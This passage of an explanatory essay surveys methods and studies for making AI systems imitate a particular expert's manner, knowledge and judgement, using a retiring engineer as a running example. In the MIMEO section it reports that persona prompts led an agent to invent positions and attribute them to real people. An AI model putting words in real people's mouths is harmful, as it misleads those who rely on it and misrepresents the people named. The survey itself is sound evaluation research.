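GPT-J is tiny by current standards and was not trained to follow instructions, so a current model would have no trouble with Madrid. The weakness about the student's own past may be harder to remove, because fine-tuning spreads a record across the weights, where no program can look up a particular email.

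### Choosing between them

| Method | What it changes | How to inspect or correct it | Material it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The passages the model reads with each question | Read the passages; delete, replace or relabel them | Useful from the first document, if it covers the question | Misses the relevant passage or fetches a view she had abandoned |
| Profile file | The instructions the model reads before it starts | Read and edit the file | A few dozen varied cases may be enough for common habits | Turns a habit with exceptions into a flat rule |
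| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Test the model, change the pairs and train again; nobody can read her rules off the weights | Usually hundreds of pairs or more | Sounds like her without deciding like her, or invents facts |

The firm can combine all three, but it should probably start with retrieval and a profile file. The engineer can read the file before she retires and strike out whatever is wrong, which she can't do with a set of weights. The file and the index will also still work when the firm moves to a newer base model, but the firm would have to repeat any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is worth trying if the imitator still gets decisions wrong where her 900 reports show a consistent pattern.

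### Finished work that hides its reasoning

The marked-up reports seldom give the engineer's reasons, so a model trained on them learns to go straight from draft to verdict. Experts' written solutions to maths problems have a milder form of this defect, because they skip steps that a human reader can fill in. Mendes and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model directly on such solutions made it worse at maths.

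Their remedy is to have the model fill in the steps. One copy of the model sees both the problem and the expert's solution, and writes out a full line of reasoning as if it were working unaided. But a copy that has seen the answer tends to force its reasoning towards it. The method therefore trains the model to be more like the copy that saw the whole solution and less like a second copy, which saw only the key intermediate results and is prone to jump from one to the next.

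Using fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts at a problem is right by up to 31%. On the harder tests, a single attempt succeeded only about 5% of the time. Such a model is useful to a mathematician who can check the answers, but a firm with 128 different recommendations about a beam would have no answer key to help it choose among them.

Prose has no answer key either, so *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the finished text. The method drafts a plan that could have led to the text, then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, keeping each rewrite that lowers the text's perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per word, so it is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. In the four-word example above, it falls from 2.7 to 1.3.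 The researchers reconstructed 20,000 plans this way and trained a small model on them, mixed with other reasoning data. Using the first drafts of the plans instead lowered the model's score for academic and engineering writing from 72.20 to 66.72, as judged by an AI model.

A plan can make a text probable without being the one its writer had in mind. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *LeAct* that a model may explain an expert's action with a plausible reason that has no bearing on it. They keep an explanation only if it makes the model more likely to arrive at the expert's action, and the method lost its advantage when they chose explanations at random. Most of their experts were game-playing programs, which had no reasoning in words to recover, so an explanation only had to be useful.

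The engineer did have reasons, but a wrong explanation of them could pass this test. She singled out ten of the hairline-crack drafts because the concrete sounded hollow. The model has no access to that fact, so it may suggest that a certain inspector tends to understate damage. If he happened to write most of the ten, that explanation would pass, and the firm would train its imitator on a suspicion of a colleague that she never held.

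*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does without reconstructed reasons. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an expert's aims from the expert's actions. The model reasons freely before answering. A critic, the same model in a second role, then compares the answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Training rewards the model for fooling the critic and the critic for choosing correctly. A model with 7 billion weights solved 57.5% of a set of maths problems after this training, compared with 42.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material and 44.2% with neither kind of training. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated its poems better than the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

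*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a critic may learn to recognise an expert by style alone. Its remedy is to show the critic expert solutions with errors added, labelled as bad, and the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer, labelled as good. The engineer's firm could make similar bad examples by keeping the wording of her comments and changing the recommendation.

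While the engineer still works there, the firm can also ask her to explain her reasoning. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, had an interviewer question an expert aloud about literary judgements and follow up whenever the expert skipped a step. An hour produced 10 to 20 training examples. They fine-tuned a small model on about 100 of these and found a modest improvement on their own measure of sensitivity to literary quality (p = 0.041, with 20 test items). No human readers judged the model's writing, so this is thin evidence that the examples work. But they are quick to collect, and at the same rate the engineer could explain all 900 reports in 45 to 90 hours.

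## How closely do such systems match the person?

Researchers have separately tested how closely such systems match a person's manner, knowledge and decisions. The evidence of a close match is strongest for manner and weakest for decisions. If the engineer reads a few of the finished imitator's reviews and says they sound exactly like her, the firm learns something about the imitator's manner, but very little about what it would do with the next cracked beam.

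### Manner

In an early experiment, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to imitate him. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without picking the best ones. They then asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

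The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his own answer among the machine's 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the remaining 98 participants, who had no such background, did hardly better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

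GPT-3 came out in 2020 and is very weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably be harder to tell apart from Dennett. The experts could also compare the machine's answers with his real one, an advantage that people who consult an imitator lack. But the scores don't show whether the model shared Dennett's views. An answer could have his tone and his kind of example but take a position he would have rejected.

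Fine-tuned models have since beaten human imitators. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) report an experiment in which 28 trained writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programmes, competed with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Each writer received 20 excerpts from an author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, and had to write up to 450 words with the same content in the same style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

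The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o summarise each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They kept the test passage out of the training material.

The same 28 writers judged the results, with three voting on each pair of human and AI texts. They didn't know which text was human and never judged their own. When the models had only the instructions, the majority preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of pairs and found it closer to the author's style in 72.0%. After fine-tuning, the majority preferred the AI text for quality in 62.2% of pairs and found it closer to the author's style in 81.1%.

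Individual votes were somewhat less lopsided. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared a trained reader's odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human text. For style, the ratio of the two rose from 0.16 to 8.16, where 1 means no preference. They estimated that a trained reader picked the fine-tuned model's text about 74% of the time.

Training a model on one author and generating enough raw text for a novel cost $25 to $276, with a median of $81. The researchers found no sign that authors with more text were imitated better. This is encouraging for anyone with a modest archive, but even the smallest collection was an author's complete books, while the engineer's marks on the 900 reports total only about 54,000 words.

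The models competed against other writers, not the authors themselves. The researchers ruled out a comparison with the author's own passage because judges might have already read it or could have found it online. The 81.1% therefore means that the models usually came closer to an author's style than a trained writer's imitation did, not that readers would mistake the result for the author's work.

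The design also gave the model most of the author's decisions. For the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary specified that the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and admires a woman who leaps from one of the towers. Moshfegh had made those choices, and the model only had to put them into words. The equivalent for the engineer would be to tell the imitator which defects to raise and what to recommend, and then judge whether its comments sounded like her.

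### Manner when there is work to do

*MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) is unusually useful here because it tests manner, knowledge and judgement with the same set of imitators. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that released the tool he tested, and he wrote the tasks and answer keys himself. However, he plainly reports several results that are unfavorable to the tool.

MIMEO is an open-source program that takes a well-known person's name, searches the web for their essays, talks, interviews and papers, and writes a profile file from up to 25 sources. It groups recurring ideas and deletes any quotation it can't match to the text it downloaded. In eight logged runs, it deleted 41 of 311 quotations. When Kassis rebuilt three files with this check switched off, 2 of their 36 quotations were invented and attributed to living people. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, though one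 was credited to the wrong source.

For the main tests, Kassis used files on four prominent figures in AI: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 did the same tasks with the MIMEO file, a one-line instruction to act as the person, a profile of similar length that a language model had written from memory, or no file. In some tests, Kassis also gave it the results of a keyword search over the same downloaded sources.

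To measure how well the agent imitated each person's manner, he had four AI models read its answers and guess which of the four people it was imitating. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. On short, open questions, such as how a first-year student should choose a thesis topic, the models recognised the person in 63% to 92% of answers written with the MIMEO file. They did at least as well when the agent used the profile written from memory, so using real sources did not make the imitation more recognisable.

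When Kassis added about 7,000 characters of background material to the same questions, recognition fell by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of profile. On engineering tasks that came with their own code and data, the judges recognised the person in only 25% to 31% of the MIMEO answers, which is hardly better than guessing. An inspector's draft, with its measurements and photographs, is more like these tasks than like an open question, so an imitator that sounds like the engineer in conversation may sound much less like them when it reviews a report.

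Kassis also asked the four judges which of two answers sounded more like the expert, and they disagreed. All four saw the same 112 pairs, each containing one answer written with the MIMEO file and one written with either the one-line persona or the from-memory profile. The MIMEO answers received 37% of the vote from Anthropic's model, 41% from xAI's, 47% from DeepSeek's and 51% from OpenAI's. Two judges chose the answers written without sources significantly more often, and the other two showed no clear preference.

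Kassis offers a hypothesis for this: a model asked whether something sounds like Karpathy has only its training to go on, so it may favour an answer based on the same popular impression of him over one with less familiar details from his actual work. Whatever the reason, a firm that relied on a single AI judge could have got either result. The judges agreed much more when they had an answer key, a list of faults or a fixed set of names to choose from.

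### Knowledge

Kassis asked the agent 40 questions about what the four people had said in public. Half were about remarks that appeared in only one of the downloaded sources, and 19 of these 20 asked for a particular quotation or phrase. The agent answered all 20 correctly with the MIMEO file, and at most 10 without any sources.

The perfect score is less impressive because Kassis took each question from the same material that MIMEO had used to write the file. Keyword search answered 15 to 17 of the questions, depending on which AI model did the marking, and with only 20 questions, its difference from MIMEO could be due to chance. So there is no good evidence that a profile file works better than a simple search of the engineer's record for finding out what she once said.

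The benefit of having any sources at all seems reliable. Kassis repeated the test with three less famous researchers, whom the base model often could not identify. The agent answered 17 of 18 questions with the MIMEO file and 6 or 7 without sources. The engineer's case is more like theirs than Karpathy's, since her name is probably not in the base model's training data.

The personas without sources also made a worse kind of mistake. With no file, the agent declined to answer obscure questions when it did not know the answer, but with the one-line instruction or the from-memory profile, it gave the wrong position on 1 to 4 of the 20 questions. Asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, both personas named residual connections, the technique that made him famous, but in the source he had named the fact that what a network learns on one task transfers to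 others. Asked for Karpathy's line about which mental work people can delegate, both personas reversed it.

The numbers are small, but all four graders found the same pattern. Telling a model to speak as a particular person evidently makes it less likely to say it doesn't know. If the firm told a base model to "review this as our chief engineer would" without giving it her record, the firm should expect the model to invent opinions and attribute them to her.

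### Judgement

Kassis tested in two ways whether the expert's judgement transferred to the agent, but neither test left enough room to detect it. In one, the agent worked on engineering tasks in which he had planted 21 faults, such as a claim about a new method that rested on a single trial. In the other, it faced 16 new situations that each called for one of the expert's principles, such as deciding whether to plan for a five- to tenfold increase in scale or an unsupported thousandfold one.

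| What the agent had | Obscure questions answered correctly, main grader (of 20) | Positions misstated, range across graders (of 20) | Planted faults found | New situations decided as the expert's principle implies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 8 | 0 | 95–97% | 15–16 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 | 94–96% | 15–16 |
| Profile from memory | 9 | 3–4 | 96–97% | 15–16 |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 | not tested | 15–16 |
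| MIMEO file | 20 | 0 | 95–96% | 15–16 |

Without a file, the agent already found nearly every fault and made nearly every expected choice. The experts' principles had become ordinary good practice, at least for this model. A file that transferred judgement perfectly would have scored about the same as one that transferred none, so these results don't show whether the files transferred any judgement.

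Kassis concludes that a better test needs cases in which the expert's documented view differs from the model's default answer, marked by people who know the expert's work. The cracked beam in the car park is such a case. If the base model would recommend a salt test and the engineer would have ordered another inspection in twelve months, the imitator's recommendation shows whose judgement it follows. A missing handrail would not help to show this, because all three would recommend the same thing.

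In the main tests, the agent always received the file. When Kassis let the agent decide whether to open the file during engineering tasks, it did so in 5 of 16 runs and never opened Sutton's. Even a faithful profile may therefore have no effect if an office's software lets the model decide whether to read it.

### Chess players

Chess comes much closer to a proper test of judgement, because websites record every move and players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied 400 amateurs from the website Lichess who had each played at least 20,000 games. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia, a family of models that predict the moves of a typical player at a given strength, on each person's games. They tested each copy on games left out of its training, skipping the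 first five moves by each side because players repeat their openings.

On average, the personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of a player's moves than the best version of Maia. Among players with 20,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 56.4%. Among players with only 1,000 games, it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the models fit chance patterns in the small sample.

The models had nevertheless learned something specific to each player. When the researchers ran all 400 on 100 games by a single player, that player's own model predicted the most moves in 98% of cases. The result was no worse when they counted only blunders, so the models had learned each player's characteristic mistakes. A chess program built to win, or one that ends up outplaying the people it learned from, would have left these out.

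A model can identify a player almost perfectly from 100 games and still get more than four moves in ten wrong, because a small advantage adds up over the thousands of moves in those games. Likewise, a system that imitates the engineer could resemble her unmistakably across 900 reports and still be wrong about a particular beam. The firm should still check individual decisions, even when the imitation is recognizably hers.

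These players were amateurs, and experts seem to be harder to model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains in their first attempts with grandmasters. They suspect that the strongest players usually find something close to the best move, which ordinary chess programs already predict. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted a later version of Maia to 16 champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, but raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. This method changed much less of the model, which may partly explain the small gain.

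If engineering is similar, the engineer's record will add little on most reports, because on those she does what any good engineer would do. The record will be useful in the minority of cases where she departs from common practice, and an average over all 900 reports could easily hide how well the imitator handles them.

Few people leave a record of 20,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes Maia4All, a system that can adapt to a player from only 20. It first learns from many players with long records. Given a newcomer's games, it finds the well-documented players whose style is most similar, starts from a blend of them, and then adjusts to the newcomer's own moves. With 20 games, its accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 51.4% for the model it was built on. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 games for a comparable gain.

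The engineer's firm might therefore benefit from keeping other reviewers' records too. With marked-up reports from a dozen senior engineers, it could first train a model on how reviewers differ, then use her 900 reports to place her among them. The analogy with chess is loose because an inspector's draft, unlike a chess position, doesn't contain everything that matters to the decision. Tang and colleagues also tried the two-stage method on the prose of individual writers. With 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from a writer, it achieved a perplexity of 16.5, slightly lower than the 16.8 from one-stage training.

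### Is it fair to count matching moves?

Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that counting exact matches penalizes a model for reproducing the natural variety in a person's play. A player who likes two moves equally will choose each about half the time, and a model that does the same will often choose a different move from the player. They propose comparing the overall pattern of moves instead.

They place each move on a two-dimensional map, where similar changes to the board should lie close together, and divide the map into a 15 × 15 grid. *P* is the share of the player's moves that falls in each square, and *Q* is the same for the model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

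JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and D(P‖M) is the sum over all squares of P × log(P/M). The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and can't exceed 1.

The average divergence between two sets of games by the same champion was 0.046. The model's divergence from the champions was 0.159 before fine-tuning and 0.141 afterwards. Letting the model look ahead at possible continuations before moving brought it closer to the champions by this measure, to 0.101, but reduced the share of exact matches from 45.5% to 26.3%.

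Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from the search spreading the model's moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the divergence without matching the champion's style any better. Their figures also suggest that the match was not very close. The two most similar champions differed by 0.101, and the improved model differed from its champion by about as much on average. Most pairs of champions were further apart.

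For the engineer's firm, the measure has a more basic weakness. Suppose she and the imitator each order urgent tests in 10% of cases, but for different buildings. The overall pattern of recommendations would be nearly the same, but the dangerous buildings would go untested. A grid of 225 squares takes some account of the position on the board, but far too little to rule out such errors. Comparing patterns is a reasonable way to study style, but safety decisions have to match case by case, with some allowance for the expert not always deciding the same case the same way.

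### Digital twins of ordinary people

The largest studies of imitation concern ordinary people, and researchers often call the imitations digital twins. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model answered a standard social survey as each person and matched that person's answers about 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

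Other tests have gone less well. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with the people they imitated in 19 surveys and experiments, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. On *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark that covers public posts, private conversations and fictional characters, models did considerably worse than people and were particularly weak at recalling the past and reproducing sentence structure.

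These studies are weaker evidence about experts than their size suggests. Most survey questions offer a few fixed answers and require no special training, and a person's age, politics and neighbourhood are already good predictors of the answer. The engineer's decision about a beam depends on technical details in the draft and on exceptions she learned over decades. Park's team could also ask participants whatever it wanted, whereas an expert's record was mostly written for other purposes. The studies do show that a twin can match a person well on one kind of question and poorly on another, which is a good reason to test the engineer's imitator on reviews and not on her general opinions.

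### How often the expert agrees with herself

Park's team was right to compare its twins with the participants' own consistency. People, including experts, do not always make the same decision twice, as Tang and colleagues point out about chess players. In a study Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported in 2007, seven experienced software professionals estimated how much work 60 tasks would take, and estimated six of the tasks twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

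Suppose the engineer asks for a test on a certain kind of draft nine times out of ten, and the tenth time lets it stand because she is tired or in a hurry. If she reviewed the same draft on two separate days, the chance that she would decide the same way both times is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The expert agrees with herself 82% of the time, and a perfect copy of her, lapses included, would agree with her at the same rate, so her self-agreement is the right ceiling for fidelity. An imitator that scores 80% on such drafts has almost nothing left to learn about her, but if she agreed with herself 98% of the time, the same score would mean that it still had a good deal to learn.

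An imitator can score above this ceiling by reproducing her usual decision without her lapses. If it asked for the test every time, it would match her 90% of the time. The extra eight points would reflect greater consistency than hers and would not make it more like her. Whether that consistency would make it a better reviewer depends on whether her usual decision is right.

The firm needs a floor as well as a ceiling. If the engineer leaves nine passages out of ten unmarked, an imitator that never marks anything agrees with her 90% of the time. The base model without her record is a more demanding floor. Suppose the base model agrees with her on 70% of the decisions that matter, the imitator agrees with her on 75%, and she agrees with herself on 82%. The record has then added 5 of the 12 available points, or about 42%. In Kassis's tests of judgement, almost no points were available. Nobody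 has measured the ceiling for matching moves in the chess studies, so it's hard to say whether a gain of four points is most of what was possible or a small part of it.

For the champions, the divergence between two sets of a player's own games was 0.046, which serves as the limit for how closely a model can match the player. By a rough calculation, fine-tuning closed about a sixth of the gap between the general model and that limit, and adding search closed about half. Some of that half may be due to the smoothing that the researchers warned about.

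The firm can measure the engineer's consistency only while she still works there. It could take 50 drafts she reviewed several years ago, remove her marks, and mix them in with her new work over a few months. Fifty drafts would give only a rough figure, and far too little evidence to justify sending reports out unread. She might remember some of the buildings, which would make her look more consistent than she is. She may also have changed her mind since, so the firm should ask her about each draft on which she now decides differently, and add the change to the imitator's profile file only if it was deliberate rather than a lapse.

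When the expert rereads the drafts, she should see only what the imitator will see. This matters most for the 40 hairline-crack drafts, because she singled out ten of them for a reason that doesn't appear in the drafts. If she rereads them without remembering the visits, she may well let all 40 stand. She would then agree with her earlier decisions on 30 of the 40, the same score as the imitator's.

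## Can the imitator be as good as the expert, or better?

Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that even a crude copy of an expert can be slightly more accurate than the expert, because the copy applies the expert's usual rule to every case and the expert sometimes doesn't. The engineer's imitator could therefore do better than she does, even though it learns from her decisions without being told which were right. Its consistency would have to make up for any mistakes it makes about her.

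### A clinician and a model of the clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used judgements by 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw only 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The actual diagnosis served as the right answer.

Goldberg modeled each clinician as a weighted sum of the 11 scores, choosing the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to build the models, so each model's only information about how the scores relate to psychosis came from the clinician. Even so, 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on.

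Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction make people judge the same profile differently on different occasions. These lapses are unrelated to the patient, so they can only reduce accuracy. A weighted sum avoids them because it always gives the same profile the same score.

The models did not need many cases. When Goldberg built them from 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they beat the clinicians they imitated 79% of the time. When he built them from 86 patients, they beat them 72% of the time. The engineer has many more examples, with 900 reports, but an inspector's draft is much harder to reduce to 11 numbers.

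### The lens model

Goldberg used the lens model to work out when a model should be more accurate than the judge it imitates. The lens model treats a judge as someone who must infer the truth from imperfect clues. Its equation splits the judge's accuracy into parts, each a correlation. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern.

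rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy: the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- **Rₑ** is how well the best possible weighted sum of the clues predicts the truth.
- **Rₛ** is how well a weighted sum of the clues predicts the judge. It falls when the judge is inconsistent, and also when the judge follows a more complicated rule.
- **G** is how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one: the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums.
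- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual rule in the right direction.

A model of the judge *is* a weighted sum, so a weighted sum predicts it perfectly. Its Rₛ is therefore 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and its accuracy is G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the model's advantage:

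G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is what the judge loses by not following the rule every time, and the second is what the judge gains by departing from it for good reasons. The model does better than the judge if the first term is larger.

For the typical clinician, Goldberg found G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. These figures give

clinician: .68 × .46 × .77 + .08 × .89 × .64 ≈ .29

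model: .68 × .46 ≈ .31

Goldberg's own average for the clinicians is .28, and the difference comes from rounding. The clinicians lost about .07 through inconsistency and recovered a little under .05 through useful departures from the model, so the model was ahead by only about .03.

Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient raised accuracy to .35, but a model of the averaged ratings reached only .33. One clinician's lapse rarely coincides with another's, so averaging had already removed most of the noise and raised Rₛ from .77 to .89. The model had little noise left to remove, and it also dropped the panel's useful departures from the rule.

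The result for single clinicians may not carry over to the engineer, because her C could be higher. Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so their departures from a weighted sum could help only if they had noticed some pattern among the scores that the sum misses. The engineer visited buildings, and anything she noticed there, such as the hollow-sounding concrete, would also count towards C. If Goldberg's other figures stayed the same, a C of about .13 would make the person as accurate as the model. A language model can capture more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can, but that would not help it account for the hollow sound.

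### How often the model wins

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of this kind. "Bootstrapping" in this field means replacing a judge with a model of the judge. The studies covered 1,110 judges, about half of them experts, and 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to predicting share prices.

Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks as favouring the models. That count seems to include some ties, because in their list the models' advantage rounds to zero on six tasks and is negative on 11. The average gain in correlation was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The gain was .12 for novices. For experts it was only .03, with an interval from −.07 to .10, so it is unclear from these studies whether modelling an expert helps at all.

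In a second analysis, which corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, the gain was .23 overall and .22 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann consider this analysis more accurate, but it covers a somewhat different set of tasks, and they warn against comparing the two directly. It also estimates what the gain would be if everything could be measured well, which few offices can do.

The smaller figure for experts is plausible. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of the same kind of research, Armstrong (2001) expects less benefit when the judge is highly skilled, because the model has less inconsistency to remove. Still, a model that only equals the expert would be valuable to a firm whose expert is about to leave.

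### Does a language model drop the lapses too?

A weighted sum always gives the same answer to the same case, but a language model can reproduce an expert's occasional lapses. In the earlier example, the engineer asks for a test on certain drafts nine times out of ten. Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the probabilities in her record, so a perfectly trained imitator would give "ask for a test" a probability of 90%. If the software samples answers from these probabilities, the imitator will fail to ask for a test about one time in ten, as she did.

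The firm can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers. Close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable one, so the imitator would ask for the test almost every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained two chess models that played better than anyone they had learned from. The researchers trained small language models on the written moves of Lichess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. They did not give the models the rules or show them a board. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at a level of roughly 1,500.

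At a temperature of 1, the model could not, in theory, outperform the best player in its data. It would play like a random mixture of those players, so its average result would be the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it plays the most common move instead. If 40% of players find the good move in a position and the rest make six different blunders, 10% each, then most players go wrong, but the good move is still the most common, and the model plays it every time.

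The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. Avoiding a few blunders matters a great deal because a blunder can lose a game outright or lead an imitator into unfamiliar positions where it makes more mistakes.

The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If 40% of players fall into the same trap and 30% find the good move, the model will fall into the trap every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that stronger players' moves varied too little. By their measure, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. They also stress that the method removes errors and gives no evidence of new reasoning.

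The engineer's record contains only one expert's judgments. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass a single expert, but their proof assumes an expert who usually gives the best answer and otherwise answers at random. Real lapses can follow a pattern. Suppose the engineer tires towards the end of long reports and passes the last few defects without proper scrutiny. The imitator can see how far down the list a defect comes, so it may learn this lapse as part of her method. If she does this more often than not, a low temperature will make the imitator do it every time.

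The firm could get more voters by adding other senior engineers' marked-up reports. Goldberg's results support this, because the averaged panel (.35) did better than the typical model of a single clinician (.31). But a system that follows the majority of a dozen engineers no longer represents this engineer, which would matter to a client who asked for her opinion.

### The mistakes an imitator keeps

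In a recent experiment, removing noise from people's estimates improved their accuracy, but only slightly. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for cities around the world. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 guesses for a city and used the curve in place of the guesses. This reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people working unaided, whose error was about 16°F, and by 0.63°F for people who could consult the figures for an American city, whose error was about 13°F. The benefit was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, and there was no clear benefit for American ones.

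The curve removes odd bumps, such as an April colder than March. But if someone forgets that July is winter in Sydney, the curve still has the seasons reversed. Nearly all of the error remained after smoothing, and people's wrong beliefs about the climate probably explain much of it.

Experts have wrong beliefs too. Armstrong describes a study from 1917 in which corn judges rated 500 ears to predict the size of the crop. The judges largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical judge matched their ratings closely, but the model's ratings had little relation to the actual yield. The judges gave too much weight to ear length. Adding more judges would not have helped, since they shared this mistake.

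In another study Armstrong reviews, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with how suspicious a patient seemed (.49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with the assaults that followed (−.03). An imitator trained on these psychiatrists would learn to rate suspicious patients as more likely to be violent.

An imitator can be worse than the expert because it is more consistent. Armstrong warns that models of mistaken experts end up "applying the wrong rules more consistently". Suppose the engineer dismisses thin, rust-stained cracks as old shrinkage nine times out of ten, but the tenth time has a vague doubt and orders a salt test. If the cracks are dangerous, her inconsistency protects one building in ten, while an imitator that always chooses her most likely answer protects none. In the equation, the benefit of consistency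 is G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ), which shrinks as her weighting gets worse and becomes a loss if G is negative.

### Learning from what happened

Training on outcomes can correct these mistakes. The firm would train the system to predict what the salt test found about a crack, instead of what the engineer wrote about it. The results for the 861 patients show how much this can add.

| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis | What it takes to build or choose it |
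|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | .46 | Diagnoses |
| Simple formula based on outcomes | .44 | Diagnoses |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 | One clinician's ratings, and diagnoses to identify the model |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 | Diagnoses to identify the clinician |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 | Every clinician's rating of every patient |
| Model of that average | .33 | All 29 clinicians' ratings of a sample |
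| Typical model of a clinician | .31 | One clinician's ratings |
| Typical clinician | .28 | The clinician |

The simple formula adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others. It beat the best clinician, and it beat the typical one by .16, about five times the gain from modelling the typical clinician.

The best model of a clinician came within .01 of the formula, so imitating the right person can work nearly as well as learning from outcomes. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without the diagnoses. Neither a clinician's consistency nor agreement with colleagues was a safe guide. Experience may be no better. In one study that Armstrong reviews, the more experienced of 16 sales managers were no better than the others at picking successful insurance agents. The engineer's firm presumably chose her for her reputation, which may rest on good outcomes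 or only on decades of confident advice.

Armstrong recommends using outcomes where they exist and imitating experts where they don't. In building inspection, outcomes exist for only some cases. The firm has laboratory results for the beams the engineer sent for testing, but usually none for those she let stand. A system trained on these results would learn a lot about the cracks that worried her and almost nothing about the thin ones she dismissed, where she may have been wrong. If she warned an owner and he repaired the beam, nobody will know whether it would have failed without the repair.

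The firm could fill part of the gap by paying for salt tests on a random sample of the cracks she dismissed. A few dozen results might reveal a common mistake, though not a rare one. If many come back positive, the firm should change the imitator's instructions, even though this would make it a less faithful copy of her.

### How much of the ability comes from the record?

Everything in Goldberg's models came from a clinician. A language model, however, already has a great deal of ability before it is given an expert's record, and by 2026 the best base models do as well as specialists on many written tests. In Kassis's engineering tasks, the agent found nearly every fault without an expert file, so a record could add very little competence. Kassis didn't give the same tasks to human engineers, so this doesn't prove that the agent was as good as an expert.

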